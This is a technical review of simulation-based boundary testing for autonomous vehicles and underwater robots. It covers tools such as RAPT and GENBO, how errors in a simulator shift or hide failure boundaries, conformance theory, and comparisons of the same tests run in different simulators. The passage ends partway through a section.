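# Limits of simulation-based boundary testing for autonomous systems

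## How automated boundary search works and what it takes from a simulator

Simulation-based boundary testing looks for the conditions under which an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a robotic submarine, stops working properly. An algorithm runs the system through thousands or millions of simulated situations and concentrates on those where a slight change turns success into failure. Engineers use the results to debug the software and to decide which tests to repeat with real hardware.

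Physical testing alone is too slow. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), which maps 235 studies, notes that a driverless car would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of road testing to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers, and that a software change can require new evidence. Developers therefore test mostly in simulation. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) notes that the driverless-taxi company Waymo had reported more than 15 billion simulated miles.

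A simulator consists of models, so the boundary that the algorithm reports is that of the simulated system. If the models misrepresent the vehicle or its surroundings, the real boundary may lie somewhere else or may not appear in the simulation at all.

### The basic terms, with an underwater vehicle

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed a boundary-testing tool for military test ranges. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) introduces it with a small example. A simulated underwater vehicle has to reach a waypoint, avoid obstacles and save enough fuel to get to a recovery point. With one obstacle at a horizontal coordinate of 0.80, the vehicle collides. With the obstacle at 0.79 and everything else unchanged, the vehicle has more room to manoeuvre and avoids the collision.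 It then abandons the waypoint and heads for the recovery point, because its software estimates that the detour would take more fuel than it has left.

The *system under test* here is the vehicle's decision-making software. A *scenario* is one fully specified test situation: the obstacle at 0.79, with a value for every other setting. The *test space* is the set of all scenarios that the chosen parameters and their ranges can describe. (Zhong and colleagues use "concrete scenario" for the single situation and "logical scenario" for the set of ranges.)

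Each run ends in a *verdict* of pass or fail, usually based on a *safety margin*, a number that measures how far the run was from failing. For a zone that the vehicle must not enter, the margin can be the closest distance between the vehicle's track and the zone's edge, with zero at the edge and negative values inside. A *performance boundary* is a place in the test space where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in outcome. When a simulator includes sensor noise or navigation drift, repeated runs of the same scenario can end differently, and the boundary widens into a band.

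### RAPT, step by step

The laboratory's tool is the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). Mullins's doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (2018), describes its algorithms in full.

The engineer first chooses which parameters to vary and how to score a run. The dissertation's main case study varies 18 parameters, including the mission's start time (which determines the tidal current), the time window for transmitting data, the positions of three small obstacles and two long barriers, and the order in which the vehicle should visit its survey areas. The scores form a tree, with "mission success" and "safety success" at the top and the conditions that each requires below them. Most of these conditions are thresholds on a measured quantity, such as distance from a waypoint. The two top scores are pass-or-fail, so a run has four possible outcomes,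 from total success to total failure. The engineer's thresholds partly determine where the boundaries lie, and RAPT can find boundaries only in something it scores.

Next comes the search. RAPT runs a first batch of randomly chosen scenarios on a computing cluster and fits a *surrogate model* to the results. The surrogate is a cheap statistical approximation of what the simulator would return, and its only job is to pick the next batch. An early version, which Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, describe, used Gaussian process regression, a technique that returns both a predicted score and an uncertainty for any untried scenario. It favoured places where the predicted score changed steeply and the uncertainty was high. The computing cost of that technique grows with the cube of the number of runs,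 so Mullins also developed a lighter measure based on nearest neighbours. For a candidate scenario it is

M = σ^g × d^v

where σ is the variance of the scores among the nearest scenarios already run, d is the average distance to those scenarios, and g and v are settings that balance the two factors. A large σ means that the neighbours disagree, so a boundary is probably close. A large d means that the search has hardly sampled the area. RAPT draws many random candidates, computes M for each without running any simulation, sends the highest-ranking ones to the simulator, and updates the surrogate with what comes back.

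When the scores are categories such as pass and fail, RAPT replaces the variance with the share of neighbour pairs that have different outcomes. Ten neighbours split five and five give 50 differing pairs out of 90, or 0.56. A split of nine and one gives 0.2. Ten identical outcomes give zero, which makes M zero too, however far away the neighbours are. RAPT therefore gives no priority to a small pocket of failures inside a wide region of success until a run happens to land in it. Broad sampling at the start is the natural way to guard against this. In preparing a later field trial, Mullins reserved 30,000 of 150,000 runs for a global search of the test space. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026), which covers other algorithms, also supports broad early sampling. It reports that plain random sampling did best in the early stages on a sharply curved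 boundary, and suggests a larger initial sample as a remedy.

After completing its allotted simulation runs, RAPT uses the results to locate boundaries. If the scores are pass-or-fail, each combination of scores is an outcome group. If they are continuous, a clustering algorithm finds the groups without needing their number in advance. A second clustering step splits each group into connected regions of the test space. For every scenario, RAPT then finds the nearest scenario in a different outcome group and keeps the two as a *boundary pair* if they are closer together than a set threshold. The engineer receives a ranked list of these pairs rather than an equation for the boundary, which would be hard to write down or use in 18 dimensions.

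A pair can explain a failure that would otherwise look arbitrary. In one pair from the case study, the scenarios differed mainly in the length of the transmission window. With the longer window, the vehicle spent its fuel trying to get past a barrier and failed the mission, but broke no safety rule. With the shorter window, it left for the transmission area earlier and had enough fuel to finish its tasks, but then became trapped between the barriers and the forbidden zone. As fuel and time ran down, its emergency rules sent it straight through the zone.

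The search's performance depends heavily on the number of parameters. On an artificial function with two inputs and known boundaries, the nearest-neighbour search converged in under 1,000 samples. With three inputs, it needed more than 10,000 to cover 90% of the boundary, although the rival methods reached only about half that coverage. Inputs that don't affect the outcome also make the search less effective, so Mullins added a step that estimates each parameter's influence and scales down the unimportant ones.

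The 18-parameter study compared a million runs chosen by this refined version with a million evenly spread ones. The search found more of the rare outcomes, and its samples were about 10% closer to the boundaries on average. That is a modest gain for such an elaborate procedure. Nobody knows what fraction of the boundaries it found, because the full set of boundaries for a realistic mission is unknown, even inside the simulator.

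### Two other ways to search

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GENBO, which varies the state of the car and leaves its surroundings unchanged. GENBO places the car in two nearly identical states, each consisting of a position, an orientation and a speed, on a simulated track that the driving software normally handles without trouble. If the software copes with both states, GENBO makes the pair harder step by step by moving the car off centre, turning it or speeding it up. It then applies binary search to the resulting sequence, testing the middle and discarding half each time, until it finds a pair in which one state leads to success and the other to failure. In the experiments, the two states of a pair were at most 0.4 metres, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees apart, and success meant staying in lane for 12.5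 seconds. GENBO runs the simulator to determine whether a state is recoverable and doesn't use a surrogate model.

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for a different boundary, between combinations of traffic situation and component error that lead to a hazard and those that do not. The error comes from one machine-learning component, such as the object detector. For example, mistaking an animal for a pedestrian may do no harm if the car stops anyway. The algorithm evolves one population of scenarios and another of component behaviours, and judges each member by how it performs when combined with members of the other population.

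They also treat the boundary as probabilistic rather than sharp. Their simulator, the open-source program CARLA, moves pedestrians at random, and neural networks can respond very differently to similar inputs, so each region of the test space has a probability of being safe. The search looks for places where that probability crosses a chosen threshold. In their experiments, it detected distinct stretches of the boundary more effectively than random search or a standard genetic algorithm, at reasonable settings for what counted as close.

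### What the simulator supplies

All three methods treat the simulator as the source of truth about outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a test set-up into six components, any of which may be real or simulated. The laboratory's underwater simulations show what each one involves:

- **Scenario**, in the narrow sense of the fixed surroundings and environmental conditions: obstacles, forbidden zones, and a tidal current that swings between 3 metres per second towards the north-east and the same speed towards the south-west.
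- **Other actors**: none in this mission. In a driving test these are the other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, together with their behaviour.
- **Sensing**: a sonar with a range of 100 metres and a 120-degree field of view.
- **Localization**, the vehicle's estimate of its own position: an inertial navigation system, which accumulates error under water. The vehicle cannot detect the forbidden zones by sonar and has only this estimate to keep it out of them.
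- **Vehicle dynamics**: a model of how the hull moves through water, with a top speed of 3 metres per second.
- **Computing and control**: the decision-making software, running on a computing cluster.

Changing an entry in this list can move the boundary even when the software under test stays the same. Mullins's formal definitions reflect this. RAPT explores the boundaries of a function that takes a scenario and returns scores, and the dissertation uses "system under test" to mean the whole simulation of the software carrying out its mission.

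*Fidelity* is how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of what it represents, and it can vary between components. For driving, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) attributes the mismatch between simulation and reality largely to sensing and vehicle dynamics, which together make the software behave differently in the two settings. Replacing a simulated component with a real one improves fidelity only for that component, so a physical control computer can still be processing artificial camera images.

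### Two approximations, and two kinds of wrong verdict

A RAPT result therefore depends on a surrogate that approximates the simulator, which in turn approximates reality. Errors in the two approximations have different consequences.

A poor surrogate directs the search to the wrong places, so it misses boundaries. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes more generally that search-based and learning-based methods cannot guarantee finding the most critical scenarios. But a poor surrogate cannot add a boundary pair that doesn't exist in the simulator, because RAPT has run both members of every pair there. More runs also reduce the harm. Neither running the pairs in the simulator nor adding more runs corrects the simulator's own errors, and if it models the current wrongly, more runs will locate the wrong boundary more precisely.

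For a single scenario, the simulated and real verdicts can combine in four ways:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in simulation** | Correct pass | False pass |
| **Fails in simulation** | False alarm | Correct failure |

A *false pass* is a scenario that passes in simulation but fails in reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result "false confidence" and attribute it to a simulator that is more benign than the world. If the real underwater vehicle turned more widely than its model and began to hit the obstacle at 0.75, every scenario between 0.75 and 0.79 would be a false pass. A *false alarm* is a scenario that fails in simulation but passes in reality, and it leads engineers to work on a defect that exists only in the simulator.

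Zhong and colleagues listed the size of this gap, and which scenarios it affects most, among the field's open problems. To reduce false alarms, they suggested counting a simulated collision only if it happens above a certain speed, since a severe crash in simulation is more likely than a light touch to correspond to a real collision.

### The designers' case for the method

RAPT's designers justify it on the grounds that field tests are expensive. Test ranges can carry out very few live runs, and according to Mullins, experts have traditionally designed these by hand, one behaviour at a time. That approach works poorly for behaviour that emerges only when several goals compete, as when a vehicle short of fuel must choose between a survey and a transmission deadline. Testers also want to challenge the vehicle without losing it. Mullins and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to pay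 for a field test whose outcome is already certain, so testers should use the runs for scenarios near a boundary, where the outcome is uncertain and a small change reveals what the software responds to. For a 2017 trial at the US Navy's range at Keyport, Washington, the team had about 120,000 simulated scenarios and permission for 24 runs on the water. RAPT's output helped them choose five boundary pairs.

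This is a good argument about where to use limited field-testing time. The simulated boundary need not match the real one exactly, and Mullins considers it unreasonable to expect identical performance in both settings, but the simulator must be right about which outcomes are certain. A field test near a simulated boundary can expose a false alarm or a nearby false pass. A false pass deep inside a region of steady simulated success will go untested, because the method selects field tests only near the simulated boundary.

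## Why errors in a simulator move or remove failure boundaries

A boundary search places field tests at the edge of the simulated failure region, so it can miss false passes farther away. How far from the edge a false pass can lie depends on the size of the simulator's error and on how steeply the safety margin changes from one scenario to the next.

Let g_S(x) be the safety margin of scenario x in simulation, and g_R(x) the margin of the real system in the same scenario. The *discrepancy* δ(x) is the difference:

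g_R(x) = g_S(x) + δ(x)

A negative δ means the simulator is too optimistic. If g_S is positive and δ is negative and larger in magnitude, the scenario is a false pass. If g_S is negative and δ is positive and larger in magnitude, it is a false alarm.

### How far a boundary moves

Take a single parameter x, such as speed, and suppose that the simulated margin reaches zero at x*. The real margin reaches zero somewhere else, at x* + Δ. Close to x*, a straight line approximates the simulated margin, so g_S(x* + Δ) ≈ g_S′(x*) × Δ, where g_S′ is the slope. If δ hardly changes over that distance, setting the real margin to zero gives 0 ≈ g_S′Δ + δ, and therefore

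Δ ≈ −δ(x*) / g_S′(x*)

With several parameters, the length of the gradient replaces the slope, and the formula gives the distance between the two boundaries, measured perpendicular to the simulated one. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022) note in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* that reliability engineers have long used such first-order expansions to estimate failure probabilities.

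A small error in the simulated margin can move the failure boundary far when the margin changes slowly with speed, because the shift equals the error divided by that rate of change. If each extra metre per second reduces the margin by 3 metres, a 3-metre error shifts the boundary by 1 m/s. If it reduces the margin by only 0.3 metres, the same error shifts the boundary by 10 m/s. An engineer who knows only that the simulator is accurate to within 3 metres can't tell how far the boundary might have shifted.

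The formula assumes that the margin varies smoothly, but some margins jump, for instance when the software switches from one plan to another. The same reasoning then applies to the quantity that triggers the switch, such as an estimate of the remaining fuel.

### A braking example

A driverless car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and detects it 30 metres ahead. The brakes take effect after a delay of t seconds, and the tyres then slow the car with a friction coefficient μ. The stopping distance is

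vt + v²/(2μg)

where g without a subscript is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The safety margin is 30 metres minus this distance.

If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, the margin reaches zero at 20.2 m/s (73 km/h). If the real values are 0.7 and 0.4 seconds, it reaches zero at 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), and every speed in between is a false pass. At 20 m/s, for example, the simulated car stops half a metre short of the obstacle, but the real car hits it at 36 km/h.

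At the simulated boundary the real car needs 37.7 metres to stop, so δ is −7.7 metres. The longer delay accounts for 4.0 metres of that and the lower friction for 3.7. The simulated margin falls by 2.77 metres for each extra metre per second, so the formula predicts a shift of −2.8 m/s and a real boundary at 17.4 m/s. The predicted shift is too large, mainly because the formula treats δ as constant, whereas its magnitude falls to 6.4 metres at the lower speed.

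The same two errors are more serious if the test varies the gradient of the road. At a fixed speed of 20 m/s, each percentage point of gradient changes the margin by only about a third of a metre. In simulation, the boundary is a 1.6% descent, and the car stops in time on any gentler descent, flat road or climb. With the real values, it stops in time only on climbs steeper than 20%. Ordinary roads are not that steep, so every simulated pass on them is false.

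### Boundaries that disappear from the simulation

An error can also erase a boundary. Suppose the real car fails only in one narrow combination of conditions, such as a wet downhill bend, and misses the required margin there by at most 0.5 metres. A simulator that overestimates the margin by 0.6 metres in those conditions will show the car passing everywhere. The first-order formula doesn't help here because it divides by the slope of the margin, which is zero where the margin is smallest.

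Missing variables have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose low sun blinds the real car's camera, so the software never detects the obstacle, but the simulator has no setting for the sun's angle. At 10 m/s the simulated car stops with more than 21 metres to spare, while the real car, driving into the sun, doesn't brake at all. The simulated margin can't change with the sun's angle, so the simulator has no corresponding failure boundary for an algorithm to find, whatever its sampling strategy and however many runs it has.

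A missing variable also makes physical tests harder to interpret. The same scenario, as the simulator defines it, passes at noon and fails in the evening, so the discrepancy between simulation and physical test is no longer a single number for each scenario. Testers who don't suspect the sun may attribute the difference to random noise.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, met a version of this problem while comparing simulated smart-home tests with real devices. They used a camera to check whether a lamp had changed state. Dusk and midday light spoiled two early sessions, and direct sun saturated the camera in some later ones. By the last round of experiments, they had made ambient light a controlled factor, using curtains. The camera was their measuring instrument, not the system under test, but the example shows that testers may add a variable to a test plan only after it has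 ruined some results.

The simulator also did not model timing realistically. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second. Checks made after the lamps had settled did not detect any of them.

### Where the errors come from

Wrong parameter values are the simplest kind of error. The braking model with a friction of 0.8, for example, has the right form but the wrong friction value. Measurements on the real car can correct that value, and the boundary then moves to the right place at every speed.

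A wrong model structure is harder to repair because no choice of parameter values fixes it. Suppose the simulator has no braking delay and engineers tune its friction until it reproduces a real stop from 10 m/s. The fitted friction is 0.45, and the boundary comes out at 16.3 m/s, which is 1.4 m/s too low, so the simulator produces false alarms. If they tune it to a stop from 30 m/s instead, the boundary comes out at 18.7 m/s, about 1 m/s too high, and the simulator produces false passes. Both versions exactly reproduce the stop used to tune them.

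Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, give a real example of missing structure. Their robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The simulator models contact between the block, the table and the arm's tip in a flat plane, but omits the arm's own motion. They divide the real system's failures into those that also occur in the model and those that arise from mismatch, disturbances or unknown causes. A predictor built only on simulation discovered failures with 11% accuracy for the arm and 36% for a small autonomous racing car.

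A missing variable can be harder to detect than wrong equations, which a tester can suspect when the fit is poor. If every physical test took place around noon, a simulator that leaves out the sun's position will still fit the data well, and the tester will have no evidence of the omission.

Finally, the simulator may be accurate but the parameter ranges too narrow. At 10 m/s, the simulated braking boundary lies at a friction of 0.18, roughly that of tyres on snow or ice. If the engineers let friction vary only between 0.5 and 0.9, the search will find no failures at that speed. This error is in the test space, and δ may be zero throughout. It is the easiest of the four errors to correct, although a wider range may include conditions in which nobody has checked the model.

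Reeb and colleagues at Bosch similarly distinguish "model misfits" from "data-shift", in which simulated inputs follow a different distribution from those in real use. They aim to put an upper limit on the real failure probability, and either problem can make an estimate from simulation too low.

### How the search makes matters worse

Ordinary random sampling would encounter simulator errors in proportion to how common they are, but a search does not, because it uses the simulator's output to choose the next test.

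Rearranging the discrepancy equation gives g_S = g_R − δ, so a scenario can have a low simulated margin because the real margin is low or because the simulator underestimates it. An algorithm that searches for low simulated margins finds both kinds of scenario. Suppose that across the test space the real margin and δ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4 metres and 2 metres. When a scenario's simulated margin is 10 metres below average, δ is on average 2 metres above its mean, so simulator error accounts for an average of 2 of those 10 metres.

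The reverse holds for scenarios that look safe. When the simulated margin is 10 metres above average, the simulator overstates the real margin by 2 metres more than usual. In this simplified example, such scenarios are still safer than most, so skipping them is reasonable. The exceptions are scenarios with rare, large errors, like the missing sun, which a normal distribution doesn't describe.

Simulator artefacts also misdirect boundary searches. If a physics engine glitch turns one of ten neighbouring passes into a crash, RAPT's disagreement score there rises from zero to 0.2, and the search runs more simulations there. If the simulator cannot reproduce a real failure, the score stays at zero.

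This also happens in embedded software testing. Testers use *fuzzers*, which generate large numbers of inputs and build on those that produce interesting behaviour, and they often run the software on an emulator instead of the real chip. According to *FirmReBugger* (2026), emulators often fire hardware interrupts more or less at random, which causes crashes from states that cannot occur on the real device. Those crashes then influence which inputs the fuzzer tries next, and engineers have to sort through them. The paper keeps these false positives in its results, marked as such, because they can reveal hidden assumptions in the software that might fail on different hardware. A driving simulator's false alarms may be similarly useful, but they still use up simulation runs.

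Several search methods filter out artefacts by repeating each failure in a better model. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a neural network stands in for the full simulation model. If a failure found with the network doesn't recur in the full model, the algorithm removes it from the search and tries again. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a search across simulators of different fidelity that rejects failures that aren't viable in the most detailed one. The method in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm* (2021) uses failures from a low-fidelity simulator as starting points for finding failures in a high-fidelity one, and drops the spurious ones.

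This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but the final check in each case is still another model. The rejection step also examines only scenarios that have already failed in at least one model, so it cannot catch a failure that every model in the chain omits.

Extra runs do not correct the error either. In the braking example, a binary search between 0 and 40 m/s narrows the simulated boundary to within 0.01 m/s after 12 runs, but that boundary is still about 2.5 m/s away from the real one. A thousand more runs would not close the gap, because none of them changes δ. Reeb and colleagues likewise conclude that no method that estimates failure probability from a surrogate gives a reliable bound on the true value.

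### The reply from conformance theory

Engineers can tolerate a discrepancy between a simulator and the real system if they know how large it can get. *Conformance theory* studies which properties of a model also hold for a real system when the behavior of the two differs by no more than a stated amount.

If |δ(x)| ≤ ε for every scenario in a region, the real safety margin there lies between g_S(x) − ε and g_S(x) + ε. Every simulated pass with a margin above ε is therefore a real pass, and every simulated failure by more than ε is a real failure. Only scenarios with a simulated margin within ε of zero remain undecided. Search artefacts also lose their importance, because the bound holds for every scenario in the region, however it was selected.

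The guarantee can extend close to the true boundary when ε only has to bound the discrepancy over a limited range of speeds. In the braking example, the discrepancy never exceeds 7.75 metres at speeds up to 20.2 m/s. With ε set to that value, the guarantee covers every speed up to 17.2 m/s, half a metre per second short of the true boundary. If the bound has to hold for speeds up to 30 m/s, ε must be 14.2 metres and the guarantee ends at 14.3 m/s.

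Researchers usually compare whole runs. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) calls two runs (τ, ε)-close if every output in either run is within ε of an output that the other run produces less than τ seconds earlier or later. The time tolerance is needed because real hardware rarely reacts at exactly the same instant as its model. Two close runs also have similar margins, since their closest distances to a fixed obstacle differ by at most ε. If the obstacle is a cyclist moving at 5 m/s, a time tolerance of 0.2 seconds can add up to another metre to that difference.

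Requirements about timing need more care. Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014), in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, derived rules for rewriting a formal requirement that the model satisfies into one that the derived system satisfies. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, give a simple example in which the model's velocity stays above 10 between time 1 and time 3. For a (τ, ε)-close system, this proves only that the velocity stays above 10 − ε between 1 + τ and 3 − τ. To establish the original requirement for the real system, engineers must show that the model meets a stricter one.

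*Model conformance for cyber-physical systems* (Roehm et al., 2019) surveys many such relations and how to choose between them. One of the more permissive, *reachset conformance*, replaces the model's single predicted path with a set of possible outputs at each moment. If the set always contains every output the real system can produce, the real system cannot produce any unsafe output outside it.

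The approach has worked on hardware. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measured the gap between simulator and robot, widened the simulator's predictions to cover it, and checked controllers against the widened predictions. The controllers succeeded in all the reported demonstrations, on small wheeled robots and on a four-legged one. A simulator can support a conclusion about reality without being exact, and conformance theory defines precisely how large its error may be.

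### Where the bound would come from

The argument is valid, but its conclusion is guaranteed only if ε holds for every scenario in the region, including those that nobody has tried on the real system.

Physical knowledge can sometimes show that a range of speeds is safe without a separate test at each one. If engineers are confident that the real friction is at least 0.6 and the real delay is at most 0.5 seconds, they can conclude that the car stops in time at every speed up to 16.1 m/s. This reasoning handles uncertain parameter values well, but it assumes that the stopping-distance equation has the right structure and that friction and delay are the only things that matter.

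Another approach is to measure the gap at many points and bound how much it can change between them. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, fit a neural network to the measured gaps and add an allowance for the unmeasured points. The allowance is the spacing between measurements multiplied by *Lipschitz constants*, which are upper limits on how steeply a function can change. For a wheeled robot in a 3-by-3 arena, the network's values at the measured points were at most 0.11 for one coordinate. The published constants and a spacing of about 0.01 give an allowance of roughly 0.2, which is most of the worst-case bound.

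The constants are estimates from the same finite data. The method also needs a dense grid, which is feasible for a robot with two coordinates and two inputs. The underwater mission had 18 parameters. Testing every combination of just two values per parameter would take 262,144 runs, and the team at Keyport had permission for 24.

Limits on steepness are also least believable in the regions that a boundary search targets. If the outcome jumps at one obstacle position in simulation and at a slightly different position in reality, then between those positions simulation and reality differ by the full size of the jump, even if the simulator is excellent on both sides. Measurements taken outside that narrow strip would not reveal the discrepancy.

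Random variation can also cause failures. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller designed with an earlier gap bound that ignored noise. They counted 44 collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point. Their new method bounds the gap in average behaviour, with a stated probability.

Both studies measure the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, which they treat as a stand-in for reality. An ε obtained this way does not account for variables that both models lack. Zhan and colleagues checked their first simulator against a second. The two agreed on every case that both covered, and only physical measurements revealed what both had missed.

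Statistics offers a weaker guarantee that requires no limit on steepness. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, state plainly that finite data cannot certify exact conformance. They widen a model just enough to cover n measured test cases, and prove that it will cover a new one with an average probability of at least

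1 − d/(n + 1)

where d is the number of adjustable uncertainty sizes in the model. For a pendulum with five such sizes and 500 measured runs, a related bound guarantees at least 95% coverage with near certainty. With 24 runs, the formula above guarantees only 80% on average.

Even a high-percentage bound holds only if the new case comes from the same distribution as the measured ones. If engineers design their test cases, the bound applies to the distribution that their design procedure produces, not to everyday operation. This is a problem for boundary search, because a model that conforms in 95% of randomly drawn scenarios may be wrong in the other 5%, and a search can concentrate on those. Engineers could get a valid bound for the kind of scenarios the search finds by drawing their physical tests at random from its output, but the regions that the search passed over would still have no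 bound.

Testers could also search for the largest discrepancy directly. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues give a model and its implementation the same inputs and use an optimisation algorithm to find the input that drives their outputs furthest apart. This is a better way to learn about δ than searching for low simulated margins. But every step requires a run of the implementation, and they describe the method as a "best effort" with probabilistic guarantees. Rausch and Oehlerking likewise say that tests which fail to find a counterexample raise confidence in conformance without proving it. In their view, deciding how many tests are enough is partly a political and social matter.

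The theory also doesn't readily apply to some systems. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that existing model-based methods cannot directly handle complex or unknown dynamics, and proposes a statistical alternative. Zhan and colleagues argue that AI agents, whose behaviour is partly random and depends on the meaning of text, don't satisfy the assumptions about dynamics that conformance proofs rely on.

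A bound measured in one setting may not hold in another, even a similar one. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that the gap for a walking robot differed between environments. The experimenters knew that the environment had changed and could measure again. The car with the blinded camera is a harder case. If its engineers run hundreds of physical braking tests at every speed and obstacle distance in the test space, all around midday, they will find a small ε that appears to cover the whole region, because the sun's angle is not one of the region's coordinates. At sunset the car fails by far more than ε, in scenarios that count as safe under the conformance argument.

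## Experiments that run the same tests in different simulators

Measuring the discrepancy between simulation and reality directly requires physical tests, which are scarce. Researchers can more easily measure how much a boundary depends on the simulator, by changing the simulator while keeping the software under test the same. If a test's verdict changes, at least one version of the simulator must be wrong about that scenario.

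### One simulator with three drift settings

The smallest such change is to a single setting. Mullins and colleagues varied the drift rate of their simulated underwater vehicle's navigation system, which is how quickly its position estimate becomes inaccurate. They first generated 40,000 scenarios from five parameters (the start time and the coordinates of one obstacle and one forbidden zone) and ran each scenario ten times with drift and random currents switched on. Three runs of one scenario ended differently: one succeeded completely, one was safe but failed the mission, and one completed the mission but broke a safety rule. The planning software does not account for error in the position estimate, so even slight drift can carry the vehicle into a forbidden zone or past its survey area.

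They then compared drift rates of 0, 0.3 and 1 metre per second. With no drift, the boundaries that RAPT found between outcomes were distinct lines. As drift increased, the lines spread and scattered until the whole test space counted as boundary. By then, a classifier trained to separate the outcomes did no better than chance.

The boundaries stayed in the same places at all three drift rates when the team grouped runs by continuous measurements of how close the vehicle came to its waypoint and its recovery point, ignoring whether it passed the thresholds. The team concluded that the vehicle's navigation was unreliable but its decision-making was stable, which helps engineers decide which part to repair. Because these boundaries persisted even when the vehicle consistently missed its target, they mark where the software changes its plan, not where the mission will succeed. To find out where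 the real vehicle fails, engineers need to measure its actual drift rate.

### A simple simulator and a detailed one

Switching to a different simulator changes many settings at once. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. They tested two driving stacks (the sets of programs that drive a car), both of which also run on real research vehicles.

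The first stack, Autoware Mini, had to handle a pedestrian crossing the road in one scenario and a slower car cutting into its lane in another. Its detailed simulator, CARLA, generates lidar data for the software to interpret and models the car as a rigid body. The simple simulator gives the software the true positions of obstacles and models the car as a two-wheeled "bicycle". The second stack, FrenetiX, had to change lanes on a busy motorway in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and in CommonRoad, which is two-dimensional.

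The paired simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. These rates hide how rarely the simulators agreed on failures, because almost all of the matching verdicts were routine passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators, so of the scenarios that failed in at least one, no more than about 7% failed in both.

The paper is inconsistent about which kind of disagreement was more common. Its text reports that most were failures that occurred only in the detailed simulator. The precision and recall figures in a footnote imply the opposite, and they match the reported agreement rates only if the labels of the two stacks are swapped. The counts from the searches are more reliable. The table gives averages over six searches, and all searches in a row had the same time budget. A failure counts as confirmed if it occurs in the detailed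 simulator.

| Situation | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | SimFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 663 tests, 17 confirmed failures | 360 tests, 76 failures | 410 tests, 247 failures |
| Car cutting in | 612 tests, 0 confirmed failures | 320 tests, 129 failures | 305 tests, 177 failures |
| Motorway lane change | 273 tests, 6 confirmed failures | 70 tests, 16 failures | 118 tests, 44 failures |

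The cut-in row is the most worrying. Six searches in the simple simulator ran nearly 3,700 tests in total without finding a failure that the detailed simulator reproduced. In searches run directly in the detailed simulator, 40% of the tests failed, so the searches in the simple one missed an entire region of failures that exists in the detailed one.

SimFusion, the method in the last column, learns from the paired runs to predict whether the two simulators will give the same verdict on a new scenario. If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, it runs the scenario only in the simple simulator. Otherwise it uses the detailed one. On average it found 2.1 times as many failures as searching in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs.

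To check what this shortcut had missed, Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and ran them in the detailed one for the first time. The failure rate was 20% in the pedestrian case and 16% in the motorway case. SimFusion had predicted that the simulators would agree on all of these scenarios. So although the method finds failures quickly, its passes are poor evidence of safety.

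The learned prediction also accounts for only part of the headline improvement. In a control experiment, SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random. The random version still found more than four-fifths as many failures as SimFusion, so much of the improvement over using the detailed simulator alone came from mixing in runs that need less computation.

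Other *multi-fidelity* searches, which combine simulations that need little computation with ones that need more, divide the runs between them differently. In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian optimization for simulation based autonomous driving systems testing*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Xing (2026) choose each new scenario and its level of detail together. Like the search in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, described earlier, their method reduces use of the most detailed simulator but cannot correct that simulator's errors.

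### Two commercial simulators

Large disagreements also occur between simulators that both aim at realism. In an early and influential comparison, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. They ran the same warning software in both and reduced the scene to a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right, without buildings or shadows. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It ran 40 times in each simulator and returned 400 scenarios from each, all collisions or near misses. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the software also failed to detect the pedestrian.

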